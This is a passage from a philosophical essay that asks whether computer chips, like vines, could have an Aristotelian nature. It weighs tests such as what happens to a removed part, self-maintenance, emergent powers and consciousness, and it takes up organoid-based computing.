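But biochemists also explain a great deal about vines by studying molecules. If explaining a whole by its parts were enough to show that it had no nature, vines might have none either. The defender needs a test that vines pass and chips fail, and that doesn't mention computation. The test could be what happens to a part when someone removes it. A transistor still switches after an engineer cuts it out of a circuit, while a leaf withers after someone picks it. However, human neurons can live for months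 in a CL1, and this doesn't show that the people whose blood or skin they came from had no natures.

Self-maintenance is another possible test. *From Maps to Metabolism* argues that consciousness depends on physical processes that organise themselves and draw on metabolism, the chemistry by which living things maintain themselves. The paper is not about artifacts, but an Aristotelian could borrow the idea. A vine uses water and light to rebuild itself, while a chip just wears out. This test would class today's data centres as artifacts on physical evidence that anyone can check. But copper and water don't rebuild themselves either, and Feser counts both as natural, so the defender would need a different test for things that aren't alive. The obvious one is whether the whole has powers that its ingredients lack. Engineers make transistors by adding traces of other elements to silicon, and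 the result can switch a current, which pure silicon can't do in the same way. The defender would have to explain why this is not a new power like those of water.

Premise 2 also leaves open one other candidate, consciousness. If the physical activity of some machine produced consciousness, as Searle and Lerchner both allow it could, the machine would have this power no matter what anyone used it to compute. There seems to be no good evidence that a rack of chips has such a power. But because there is no agreed test for consciousness, a lack of evidence counts for less here than it does with transistors.

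The defender also has to make the case again for each kind of hardware. Scientific American mentions Brainoware, which Feng Guo of Indiana University Bloomington and his colleagues introduced in 2023. It computes with organoids, small three-dimensional pieces of brain tissue. Knowing how transistors work doesn't help with an organoid. Biologists would have to find out whether the tissue develops and maintains itself as one living thing, and the answer wouldn't depend on what people used it to compute.
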